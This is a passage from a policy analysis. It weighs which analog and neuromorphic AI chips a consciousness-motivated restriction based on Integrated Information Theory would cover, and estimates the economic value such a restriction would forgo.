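If technical limits mean the best analog chip will only ever be slightly more efficient than the best digital one, a society that gives up analog chips loses only that small difference. But those limits have to apply to the best chips that anyone could build, and some of today's problems affect only particular designs. Flash and capacitors already avoid most of the drift in phase-change memory, and designers are learning to use coarser converters. It is harder for analog chips to avoid needing a digital part, or to escape competition from digital chips that also keep weights close to the arithmetic. These two constraints suggest that analog chips will remain perhaps a few times more efficient on most AI tasks, not a hundred times.

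The benefits that a business obstacle blocks count toward the cost of a restriction only if someone would eventually have overcome the obstacle. If Nvidia's lead in software kept customers away from analog chips forever, society would miss out on their benefits with or without a restriction. Groq's experience suggests that such obstacles can disappear quickly. It went from a few million dollars in annual revenue to a $20 billion deal in about two years, after demand for language models created a market for what its chips did well. A severe shortage of electricity could similarly create a market for analog chips.

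Technical and business obstacles can also reinforce each other. Ozcelik believes that a newcomer needs at least a hundredfold advantage to challenge Nvidia in data centers. If the other 5 percent of the work reduces Mythic's hundredfold advantage to a 17-fold one, customers may not think it's enough to justify switching. But a 17-fold energy saving, or even a fivefold one, could still benefit society a lot, and a restriction would rule out that benefit even if the chip had failed in the market.

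## Which of these chips would a restriction cover?

A narrow restriction would probably not cover the chips that Mythic and BrainChip sell, but it would cover the oscillator chips that Unconventional AI plans to build. A wide restriction would cover all of them. A company's record is evidence about the cost of a restriction only if the restriction would have stopped its chips.

Deciding which chips a restriction would cover takes some inference. Supporters of IIT have analyzed a very small model of an ordinary computer in detail, but nobody appears to have published a calculation of Φ for any of these chips.

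### Why loops matter

Tononi and Koch find Φ by cutting a system in one direction at a time. Suppose a system has two switches, and each copies the other's last position. Cutting the connection in either direction stops one switch from responding to the other. Every cut therefore changes how the system behaves, so Φ is above zero.

Now suppose A copies a signal from outside and B copies A. B sends nothing back to A, so a cut from B to A changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for a one-way chain of any length, however useful its output.

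Loops alone don't guarantee a high Φ. Chandaria and colleagues show two networks of six on-off units each. The first, in which signals mostly flow one way, has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, the unit IIT uses. The second, which has many loops and varied connections, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits. Variety matters because a system whose parts all do the same thing has few distinct states. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why people can lose consciousness during a seizure, when neurons across much of the brain fire together.

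### A computer with 117 parts

Findlay and colleagues asked whether a computer would have the same Φ as a system it simulates. The simulated system had four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. It therefore had 16 possible states, and a table with 16 rows can describe what it does next.

They then designed a basic computer out of 117 on-off units and had it simulate the original:

1. One set of units holds the current state of P, Q, R and S.
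2. Another set stores the table.
3. A selecting circuit uses the current state to find the next one in the table.
4. A buffer holds the result until a clock lets the computer update its record.

The computer needs eight updates to work out one step of the original, but it goes through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

Marshall and colleagues explain that the original four-unit system forms a single whole with a Φ of 391.25, while the computer splits into 24 small groups, none with a Φ above 6. When they replaced the original with a different four-unit system, the new system's causal structure was very different, but the computer's groups stayed small and simple. Treating logic gates or registers as single larger parts didn't produce a match either.

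Marshall and colleagues attribute the result to bottlenecks, the few central parts that most influences in this kind of computer have to pass through. They argue that a larger computer with the same layout would also split up, whatever it simulated.

The original system's units were also on-off units, so the analysis does not distinguish analog from digital. It depends on whether many parts affect one another directly. An analog circuit with a one-way flow would have a Φ of zero, while a digital circuit could in principle have a high one. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, under IIT, a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a person if someone built it large enough. In his reply, Tononi accepted that a big grid of simple logic gates could be conscious.

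The analysis also covers only one design. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to AI consciousness, notes that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why ordinary computers could not be conscious under IIT. Findlay and colleagues answer this for a computer that looks up one instruction at a time. Their model does not include the thousands of calculations a GPU does in parallel. A GPU still relies on shared memory and a central supply of instructions, so the same reasoning probably applies, but nobody has shown this by calculation.

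### What IIT's supporters expect from brain-like hardware

Tononi and Koch have long treated brain-like hardware as a possible exception. In a note to a 2014 preprint of their paper, they wrote that a neuromorphic model of the brain might one day approach human consciousness, provided that it worked at the hardware level and did not rely on software running on a digital computer. They cited a small pattern-recognition network that had run on an analog chip from Heidelberg, where BrainScaleS was also developed.

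Koch has since repeated the idea more forcefully. In 2019 he told GeekWire that consciousness has to do with how hardware is structured and interconnected. He suggested in an interview for Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* that neuromorphic engineering or perhaps quantum computers could produce human-level consciousness. The abstract of his talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* states that human-level consciousness "requires neuromorphic computer architectures."

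Even if Koch is right that such an architecture is necessary, it may not be enough. He also uses "neuromorphic" much more narrowly than chip companies do. He means a machine modeled on the human brain, which has little in common with a chip that skips multiplications by zero.

Marshall and colleagues propose to find out by modeling a neuromorphic computer and analyzing it in the same way as the 117-part one. They suggest BrainScaleS as a practical platform for such simulations. The analysis could show that the machine has little integrated structure, that it has a rich structure unrelated to whatever it is simulating, or that its structure resembles that of the simulated system. A rich but unrelated structure would be especially awkward for a regulator, because the machine might then have experiences that had nothing to do with its task.

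### Sorting the chips

Mythic's analog arrays come closest to the one-way chain, because the result of a multiplication does not affect the inputs. A network can feed its results back into an array later, but only through converters and digital logic. The cells affect one another slightly because they share wires, but designers treat this as an error and try to suppress it. EnCharge's capacitors and Neurophos's light beams also multiply in one direction, so they probably belong in the same group.

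Rain is harder to place because it changed its design. Its early circuits computed by letting voltages affect one another until they settled, so a narrow restriction would probably have covered them, but it would not have covered the later digital design.

Akida and Loihi 2 are digital, and their neurons are mostly numbers in memory that shared circuits update in turn. If two simulated neurons send each other signals, the loop may exist only in the addresses of the messages. In IIT, Φ depends on the physical circuits, which resemble those of other digital chips. But both designs spread memory and processing over many small units, so they lack the single central bottleneck of the 117-part computer. Marshall and colleagues expect distributed designs to support integrated information better. These chips therefore probably have a low Φ, but this is less certain than for Mythic's.

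Under IIT, a silent part of a chip still counts as long as it could respond, so an event-driven chip would not avoid a restriction just because most of it is idle most of the time. Only parts that cannot respond, such as those without power, don't count.

In BrainScaleS, a neuron's pulses can travel through other physical neurons and back to it. This is the kind of hardware that Tononi and Koch had in mind, though at a tiny fraction of a brain's size. Its Φ would depend on how researchers set it up, because they can also connect the neurons in a one-way network. Innatera's Pulsar also contains analog spiking circuits, and a narrow restriction might cover it if those circuits form loops.

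Unconventional's planned chip has the clearest physical feedback, since its oscillators would influence one another throughout the computation. The company's image generator, Un-0, is still a simulation, so under IIT it is no different from any other program, but the same model could have a high Φ if it ran on real oscillators. The small group of oscillators that sets what Un-0 draws would not be part of the whole, because the other oscillators don't influence it. If all the oscillators fell into step, Φ would probably be low, as in a seizure, but Un-0 needs many different patterns of phases to make different pictures.

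| Type of chip | Example | Physical loops while computing | Likely Φ under IIT | Narrow restriction | Wide restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital processor | Nvidia's GPUs | Small ones, in memory cells and logic | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
| One-way analog multiplier with digital logic | Mythic's M1 | None intended in the analog arrays | Low | Not covered | Covered |
| Digital event-driven chip | Akida, Loihi 2 | Mostly simulated | Probably low | Probably not covered | Covered |
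| Analog spiking circuits with feedback | BrainScaleS | Yes, if researchers connect it that way | Possibly high | Covered | Covered |
| Coupled oscillators | Unconventional's planned chip | Yes | Possibly high | Covered | Covered |

Every entry in the Φ column is an inference. The entry for ordinary processors has the most support because it extends the analysis of the 117-part computer.

### Few sales under one rule, many odd cases under the other

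A narrow restriction would cover almost no chips sold so far. BrainScaleS is a research tool, and Unconventional has only test chips. Innatera is the main possible exception, but it has not published its sales. Nearly all of the cost of a narrow restriction would therefore come from chips that do not exist yet, and it can't be estimated directly from Mythic's and BrainChip's revenue or from Syntiant's tens of millions of digital processors.

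A wide restriction would cover many more products, including several of no special concern under IIT. Mythic's one-way arrays may be even less integrated than an ordinary processor. Some conventional AI processors save energy in the same ways as Akida, so a rule based on the word "neuromorphic" could ban Akida but allow a very similar chip whose maker never used the word. Companies could also change how they describe their products, as SpiNNcloud did when it became Sparxity.

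A restriction on "analog" hardware would also cover nearly every phone, because phones use analog circuits for the radio, microphone and camera. Lawmakers would have to specify that the rule applied only to circuits that carry out an AI model's calculations.

Even a wide restriction would not cover everything that IIT gives reason to worry about. It would not apply to a large digital grid like the one Aaronson described if a company built one and called it an accelerator.

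Biological computationalism, a view Chandaria and colleagues discuss, gives some support for a wider rule from outside IIT. It holds that consciousness may depend on continuous signals and on processes at many scales, from molecules to the whole brain, that constantly affect one another. Analog chips use continuous signals, but Mythic's converters and digital logic separate the parts of its system cleanly, so it lacks the second feature. The view therefore gives a modest reason to be cautious about some analog chips, but not about Akida, which is digital.

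### Many researchers reject IIT

A government that based a law on IIT would be choosing a theory that some researchers consider unscientific. In September 2023 a group of critics posted a letter calling IIT pseudoscience, in response to publicity about an experiment that compared it with a rival theory. They argued that the experiment had not tested IIT's fundamental claims and objected that the theory could imply that even plants are slightly conscious (The New York Times, 2025). More than 100 academics have called IIT pseudoscience, according to *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025).

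The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, replied that the theory accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms. It blamed the attack on a crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a matter of computation, and said the original letter "had much fervor and little fact." Gomez-Marin and Seth assessed the accusation in a separate commentary and looked for positive lessons in the dispute.

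An example from IIT itself shows why the theory is so difficult to test on machines. Tononi and Koch accept that for any network with feedback, someone could build a one-way network that gives the same outputs, at least for a limited time. Under IIT, the one-way network has a Φ of zero. But both networks would get the same results on every behavioral test, including being asked whether they were conscious.

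Supporters can point to better evidence from people. IIT predicts that a conscious brain will respond to a disturbance in a complex, widespread way. Researchers tested this by applying a magnetic pulse to the brain and recording the electrical response, which gave them a measure that distinguishes well between conscious and unconscious patients. But this measure is not Φ, and someone could accept it as a medical test without believing that an oscillator chip might feel something. Marshall and colleagues themselves write that confidence in conclusions about machines depends on how well the theory has been tested in humans.

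A cheap precaution could be worthwhile even if IIT is doubtful, but that argument supports a narrow restriction much better than a wide one. Mythic's and BrainChip's products would probably have a low Φ even if IIT were true. And if lawmakers gave IIT a 5 percent chance of being right, that would leave 95 percent for other views, and under some of those views the chips that the rule permits are the dangerous ones.

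### The software might be what matters

Marshall and colleagues reject computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, but acknowledge that it is the dominant view. If it is correct, a digital AI system could become sentient on hardware that fully complies with the restriction.

That risk may grow as AI improves. Chandaria and colleagues argue that the features tied to consciousness in functionalist theories overlap with those needed for general intelligence. If so, more capable systems would be stronger candidates for consciousness under those theories, but would still have a very low Φ under IIT when run on ordinary chips. Companies might also cite their use of approved chips as proof that their systems could not suffer.

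Supporters of a restriction could answer that it is meant to address only one risk. Suppose lawmakers think there is a 20 percent chance that IIT is right and a 50 percent chance that functionalism is. Moving a model to a digital chip could remove the danger if IIT is right but not if functionalism is, so lawmakers would also need other protections, such as the software designs Hoel proposes. The restriction would still be worthwhile if its benefits in the 20 percent case justified its full cost.

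Functionalists might also have some reason to support a narrow restriction. Chandaria and colleagues point out that two systems with the same physical causal structure carry out the same computation. A chip that reproduced the causal structure of a conscious brain would therefore be conscious on both theories, while a digital simulation of that brain would be conscious only on the functionalist one. But this argument applies only to close copies of a brain, so it doesn't cover an image generator made of oscillators.

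### A regulator would need a stand-in for Φ

*Integrated information theory* (2026) explains that the current version of IIT has a mathematical procedure that is supposed to apply to any physical system. But the procedure quickly becomes impossible to carry out as the number of units grows. Four on-off units have 16 possible states, while 117 have about 1.7 × 10³⁵. Findlay and colleagues could analyze their computer only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Even if each oscillator had only two states, a chip with 16,384 oscillators, as many as in the largest version of Un-0, would have a number of possible states 4,933 digits long. The procedure also requires comparing different groups of parts, ways of cutting them and levels of detail.

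A regulator would at least know how the chip was wired, which researchers don't know for a brain. Simpler measures of integrated information exist, but Marshall and colleagues warn that nobody has systematically validated them against the theory's own measure. They plan to test approximations on small networks, where exact answers are available, and estimate how the errors grow with network size. A regulator could not safely rely on such estimates until that work was done.

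Another option is to regulate a physical feature that engineers can check, such as the size of the largest group of parts in which every part can affect every other without the signal passing through a converter, a memory or a shared processor. The rule would have to allow small groups, because every digital chip contains small loops of parts that affect each other. A common memory cell, for example, stores a bit with two circuits that keep each other in the same state. Tononi and Koch accept that even a light sensor with a one-bit memory might have a trace of experience, but a rule that banned all loops for that reason would ban computers altogether.

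With a limit of 1,000 parts, memory cells and Mythic's arrays would pass, while an oscillator chip as large as Un-0 would fail. But the limit could wrongly ban a low-Φ chip whose oscillators all moved in step. It would also wrongly allow the four-unit system with a Φ of 391.25, and a much larger digital grid if each unit kept its state in a memory. Manufacturers could stay under the limit by dividing a large oscillator network into small groups joined by converters, and nobody knows how much that would lower its Φ.

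The regulator would also have to decide whether to approve chips or particular uses of them. BrainScaleS could pass with a one-way network and fail hours later if it were reconfigured with loops. Banning every chip that can form large loops would be easier to enforce, but it would stop uses that raise no concern under IIT. Regulating each use would avoid this, but inspectors would need to know how every chip was set up after it was sold.

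## How much economic value would a restriction give up?

The chips that a restriction would cover have earned so little that banning them years ago would have cost almost nothing in lost sales. Their future value is much less certain. Under middling assumptions, a narrow restriction would give up about $300 million a year around 2030, and a wide one about $900 million. The world might be spending $600 billion a year on AI computing by then. If electricity is scarce and the chips work very well, the cost could reach tens of billions of dollars a year.

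### A formula for forgone value

The forgone value of each type of restricted chip depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the chip would succeed without the restriction.
- *b* is the benefit a successful chip would bring each year, beyond the best permitted alternative.
- *t* is the number of years by which the restriction delays that benefit.

The total is the sum of *p* × *b* × *t* over all the restricted types.

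Suppose a restriction delays two chips by ten years. A hearing-aid chip has a 10 percent chance of success and would bring a benefit of $200 million a year if it succeeded. A data-center chip has a 2 percent chance of success and would bring $5 billion a year. The expected loss is $200 million for the hearing-aid chip and $1 billion for the data-center chip, so most of it comes from a chip with a 98 percent chance of failing.

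The delay can differ from the length of the restriction. If a chip needs five more years of development and a ten-year restriction also stops the research, the chip arrives in year 15 instead of year 5, and society loses ten years of benefits. If the research can continue, the chip is ready when the restriction ends, and society loses only five.

The best permitted alternative also depends on what the rule bans. A narrow restriction would still allow one-way analog chips like Mythic's. Even if oscillator chips worked, banning them would give up little economic value if the one-way chips turned out to be nearly as good.

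Revenue, investment and market forecasts are much easier to find than *b*, but none of them measures it. Suppose a drone maker pays $20 for a neuromorphic chip that is worth $25 to it, when it could have bought a digital chip worth $24 for the same price. A ban would remove $20 of neuromorphic revenue but cost the drone maker only $1. Investment is what people spend in the hope of a profit, and after a ban much of the money and talent could go to other projects. A market forecast is a guess about future revenue, so it has the same problem as revenue and may also be wrong.

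### Sales so far

BrainChip had revenue of about $2.1 million in the 12 months to June 2026. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, a rate that matches BrainChip's annual revenue in less than three minutes.

Most of the other companies a wide restriction would cover don't publish their revenue. Even if all the covered companies together had revenue of $50 million a year, which is probably a high estimate, Nvidia's data center business would match that in about an hour. Under a narrow restriction, the covered sales would probably be close to zero.

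Many of these customers could have used a digital chip instead, so a restriction would probably have given up even less value so far. BrainChip's operating expenses in the first half of 2026 were also 11 times its revenue, so up to now the company has used far more resources than its customers have paid for.

Nvidia's revenue gives an idea of how much a successful rival could earn, though it isn't a measure of forgone value either. One percent of its current data center sales would be $4.3 billion a year. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its products, so a rival could also save customers a lot of money by forcing prices down. But most of that saving would come out of Nvidia's profits, and a digital rival could force prices down just as well.

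### What a $20 billion forecast includes

BrainChip expects to compete in a much larger market. Its announcement in Semicon Leaders Asia's *BrainChip Secures $25M to Advance Akida Neuromorphic AI Platform* (2025) cites a forecast that the neuromorphic computing market will grow by 19.9 percent a year from 2024, reaching $20.27 billion by 2030. That implies a market of about $6.8 billion in 2024, when BrainChip's revenue was $0.4 million.

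The forecast comes from the market-research firm Grand View Research. An earlier edition gave the same figure for 2030 and included software and services as well as hardware. That edition attributed 58 percent of 2022 revenue to consumer electronics, or about $2.5 billion. No company is known to have sold neuromorphic consumer products on close to that scale, so the total probably includes many products that a restriction would not affect. The companies profiled include Intel, IBM, Qualcomm and Samsung, but not BrainChip.

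Other firms' estimates are very different. MarketsandMarkets' *Neuromorphic Computing Market* puts the whole market, including processors, memory, sensors and software, at only $28.5 million in 2024. A 360iResearch forecast listed by the reseller GII covers Hailo, Kneron and DEEPX, which sell fairly conventional digital AI chips. Another 360iResearch report listed by GII gives a figure about a fifth as large.

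| Forecast | Market in 2024 | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand View Research | $6.8 billion (implied) | $20.27 billion |
| 360iResearch, larger estimate | $2.33 billion | $9.09 billion |
| 360iResearch, smaller estimate | $460 million | $1.48 billion |
| MarketsandMarkets | $28.5 million | $1.33 billion |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 15 for 2030 and by a factor of about 240 for 2024. The firms must be counting different things to disagree this much about the present.

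MarketsandMarkets' figure for 2024 best fits the companies' known sales, but the firm forecasts that the market will grow 46-fold from 2024 to 2030. About 70 percent of its interviews were with suppliers, who have reason to be optimistic.

### Electricity's share of the cost of AI computing

The main promise of these chips is to save energy, so their value in data centers depends on how much energy costs. The research organization Epoch AI has modeled a typical US data center whose computing equipment can draw 1 gigawatt. The center costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their lifetimes. Epoch AI's assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million:

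1. The equipment runs at 71 percent of its capacity on average, and cooling and other losses add 14 percent, so the site draws about 0.81 gigawatts.
2. Over a year, that comes to 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours.
3. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about $590 million.

Electricity therefore makes up about 7 percent of the total cost. The share falls to 4.5 percent if the equipment lasts only three years, because the owner replaces the chips more often, and rises to 8.4 percent if it lasts seven.

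Worldwide, data centers' electricity also costs little compared with chips. According to International Energy Agency estimates reported by Our World in Data, data centers of all kinds used about 485 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. At Epoch AI's price, that electricity would cost about $40 billion, less than half of what Nvidia's data center business takes in each quarter.

If everything in a data center used a tenth of the energy, the total cost would fall by about 6 percent. A more efficient AI chip would save less. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs draw only about 41 percent of the power in a leading AI data center at its busiest. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses. If a new chip did the GPUs' work with a tenth of the energy, and cooling and losses fell in proportion to the equipment's power, the site's power use would fall by about half. That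 would save about $300 million a year, or 3.6 percent of the total cost.

A new data center could save more, because it would need fewer transformers, generators and cooling systems. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article about a report by the research firm Bernstein, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the cost of building a data center. These systems last longer than chips, so they make up a smaller share of annual costs, perhaps a fifth. Halving the site's power use might save up to about another 10 percent of annual costs. The owner of an existing data center has already paid for this equipment and would save little beyond the electricity.

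### When power is the limit

The gain is much larger if a company can't get more power. Suppose a 1-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year and its customers value the computing at $12.75 billion, 50 percent more. Chips that use a tenth of the energy would let the same site do about 2.1 times as much work. If they cost the same per unit of work as digital chips, the extra computing would be worth about $13.6 billion and cost about $9.1 billion, for a net gain of about $4.5 billion a year. That is 15 times the saving on electricity.

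Analysts disagree about whether power really is the limit. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that electricity is the main bottleneck, because new sites and power plants wait so long to join the grid. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, but 55 months by 2023. In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to the main Texas grid had asked for 143.5 gigawatts, far above the grid's record demand of 85.9 gigawatts. Many such requests are speculative, though, and developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made to US grids since 2000. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also describes a severe near-term shortage.

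In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) thinks the United States will probably manage to supply enough power for AI. Operators already pay so much for chips that they can afford expensive electricity, and some have built their own gas turbines. xAI used turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky also cites an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their annual use by 0.25 percent. This would be hard to arrange but wouldn't require a new kind of chip.

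Both views could be right about different periods. Power is scarce at many sites in 2026, but analog chips for data centers won't be available in quantity for years, and by then companies may have found other ways to get power. The price of those alternatives also limits how much efficient chips can be worth. If a company could buy off-grid electricity at three times the grid price, its annual bill for a 1-gigawatt site would rise to about $1.8 billion. A chip that halved the site's power use would then save about $0.9 billion a year, far less than $4.5 billion.

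### Low, middle and high estimates

Works in Progress cites a projection that AI computing will draw 100 gigawatts worldwide in about 2030. About 70 of those gigawatts would go to the computing equipment and the rest to cooling and losses. At Epoch AI's $8.5 billion per gigawatt, the 70 gigawatts of computing would cost roughly $600 billion a year. The true figure could well be higher. Ostrovsky writes that US data centers alone could need 100 gigawatts by then if the trend continues.

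The next step is to guess how good the restricted chips would be and how much of the work they would take over. The low and middle cases assume that they would have a threefold energy advantage over the best digital chip. A much larger advantage is unlikely because they would still need digital parts and competing digital chips keep improving. The chances of success are judgments, because no data can settle them.

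| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy advantage over the best digital chip | 3 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Share of AI computing the chips would take over | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Sites where power is the limit | None | A quarter | All |
| Benefit per gigawatt each year | $0.23 billion | $0.83 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Total benefit each year, if the chips succeed | $0.8 billion | $5.8 billion | $95 billion |
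| Chance of success, chips under a narrow restriction | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of success, chips under a wide restriction | 3% | 15% | 35% |

In the middle case, 10 percent of the computing is 7 gigawatts. The chips save $0.23 billion per gigawatt at the three-quarters of sites with enough power and add $2.6 billion per gigawatt at the rest, for an average of $0.83 billion. Over 7 gigawatts, that comes to $5.8 billion a year if the chips succeed. At a 5 percent chance of success, a narrow restriction would give up an expected $290 million a year.

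The chance that a wide restriction would give up economic value is the chance that at least one of the chip types it covers would succeed. Adding up the full benefit of each type would count some of the work twice, because oscillator chips and Mythic's chips would compete for the same customers.

Edge devices need a separate estimate, which can use the market forecasts:

- The low case assumes sales of $100 million a year, a benefit beyond digital chips worth 10 percent of sales, and a 10 percent chance of success.
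- The middle case uses MarketsandMarkets' $1.3 billion, with a benefit of 25 percent and a 20 percent chance.
- The high case uses Grand View Research's $20 billion, with a benefit of 50 percent and a 30 percent chance.

A narrow restriction might cover a tenth of these edge chips, mainly analog spiking designs with feedback.

| Expected loss each year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: data centers | $8 million | $290 million | $14 billion |
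| Narrow: edge devices | Under $1 million | $7 million | $0.3 billion |
| **Narrow: total** | **$8 million** | **$300 million** | **$15 billion** |
| Wide: data centers | $24 million | $870 million | $33 billion |
| Wide: edge devices | $1 million | $66 million | $3 billion |
| **Wide: total** | **$25 million** | **$930 million** | **$36 billion** |

In the middle case, a narrow restriction would cost about 0.05 percent of the world's spending on AI computing each year, and a wide one about 0.16 percent. If the restriction delayed the chips by ten years and the annual loss stayed the same, the total would be about $3 billion for the narrow restriction and $9 billion for the wide one. Nvidia's data center business currently takes in $3 billion in about three days and $9 billion in about eight.

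In the high case, a wide restriction would cost the equivalent of 6 percent of all spending on AI computing. But this case requires several favorable assumptions to hold at once, including a shortage of power at every site, so the figure is better read as an upper limit for this method than as a likely outcome.

The availability of power affects the expected loss more than any technical detail does. In the middle case, a narrow restriction has an expected loss of $290 million in data centers. With the other assumptions unchanged, that loss falls to about $80 million if every site has enough power and rises to about $920 million if power is the limit at every site.

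The estimates leave out savings on electrical transformers and cooling equipment, which could raise the middle estimates for data centers by about half and the low ones nearly fourfold. They also leave out the cost of developing the banned chips, which a restriction would save, so including it would lower the estimates. Unconventional AI alone has raised $475 million, more than a narrow restriction would give up in 50 years in the low case.

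The middle estimate of the economic value lost is about three times as high for a wide restriction as for a narrow one. The extra loss of roughly $600 million a year would mostly come from banning chips like Mythic's and BrainChip's, which probably have a low Φ anyway. The wide restriction therefore looks like poor value for a government worried about IIT.

### Do decades of small sales show that a restriction would be cheap?

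The argument that a restriction would give up little economic value is that nobody is known to have built a large business on an analog or neuromorphic AI processor in the four decades since neuromorphic engineering began. Syntiant and Rain switched from analog circuits to digital ones. Under a restriction, customers could also still buy ordinary digital chips that use some of the same energy-saving ideas.

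The opposing argument is that past sales are a poor guide to the value of technologies that rarely succeed but are worth a great deal when they do. Few people used GPUs for neural networks in 2005, so an estimate of the cost of banning that use, based on sales at the time, would have been close to zero. That business now earns Nvidia more than $100 billion a quarter. But this example is chosen with hindsight, and many other technologies that sold very little in 2005 still do.

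Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives, so a good idea can lose for a long time. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them, and progress was slow until GPUs became easy to program. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with a few GPUs.

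Spiking networks and analog chips may have been unlucky in the same way. Researchers develop new networks on GPUs, so they tend to choose designs that GPUs run well. Programmers then write software for those designs, and chip factories improve the processes that digital companies pay for. An analog chip has to compete with the results of all that work, even if it would have been the better choice with equal investment in both technologies.

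The hardware lottery means that poor sales don't prove analog chips are worse, though it doesn't show that they are better. GPUs also had help that analog AI chips lack, because video game sales paid for years of GPU development before AI researchers needed the chips.

The poor sales should lower expectations more if a success would have shown up early. Suppose someone initially gives a type of chip a 20 percent chance of ever succeeding.

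- If a successful type would have had a 50 percent chance of succeeding by now, its failure to do so lowers the estimate to about 11 percent.
- If it would have had a 90 percent chance, the estimate falls to about 2 percent.

The second calculation fits digital neuromorphic chips for edge devices better, because companies have sold them for years and customers have been able to compare them with the alternatives. It doesn't fit oscillator chips, because nobody has offered one for sale as an AI processor, so the lack of sales is almost no evidence about them. The argument from past sales is therefore stronger for chips that only a wide restriction would ban than for those that a narrow one would ban.

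A restriction could also make the lottery worse. If companies couldn't sell oscillator chips for ten years, few students would learn to design them and few programmers would write software for them. The chips might then arrive much more than ten years late, which would raise *t* in the formula. Allowing small research systems would reduce the extra delay.

### Costs outside sales

The price of a chip can be a poor measure of its value in defense. BrainChip has launched one demonstration system that uses Akida to identify objects in radar signals and another that classifies radio signals. It is also developing models to detect threats in electronic warfare. An army might value an early warning at far more than the chip's price of about $20.

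The loss would still depend on how well a digital chip could do the same job. For example, the best digital chip might use 3 watts where a neuromorphic one uses 1.

- On a drone whose motors and other equipment draw 200 watts, the digital chip would shorten the flight by about 1 percent.
- In a hidden ground sensor whose other parts use half a watt, the battery would last less than half as long.

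A restriction would therefore matter most for small devices that have to run unattended for a long time.

Medical implants are another example, because replacing the battery can require surgery. MarketsandMarkets lists longer battery life in implants as one reason to expect demand for neuromorphic chips. If such a chip made each battery last ten years instead of seven, a patient with the implant for 30 years would need two replacements instead of four. The chip might add only a few dollars to its maker's revenue, but it would spare the patient two operations. A government could avoid most of this loss by exempting medical devices, and a narrow rule with a size limit would probably allow the small circuits in implants anyway.

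Scientific research would be harder to protect with an exemption. A narrow restriction would cover BrainScaleS because of the same physical feedback that makes it useful to neuroscientists. Banning such machines could slow research on learning and brain disease, a loss that would not appear in sales figures. A ban could also make it harder to find out whether the restriction was necessary, because researchers would want real hardware to check the neuromorphic model that Marshall and colleagues propose to analyze. Licensing a limited number of research machines would preserve much of this value but leave some of the risk that the restriction was meant to remove.

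A restriction in only one country could move production elsewhere. Companies in this field are already spread across the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and Australia, and many rely on factories abroad. The country with the rule would lose jobs, tax revenue and expertise, but other countries would gain much of that, so the world as a whole would lose less. The rule would also provide less protection, since the chips would still exist. The company Unconventional plans to sell computing over the internet, so customers in a country that banned its chips could still send prompts to oscillators abroad. To prevent that, the government would also have to regulate the use of foreign computing services, or persuade other countries to adopt the same rule.
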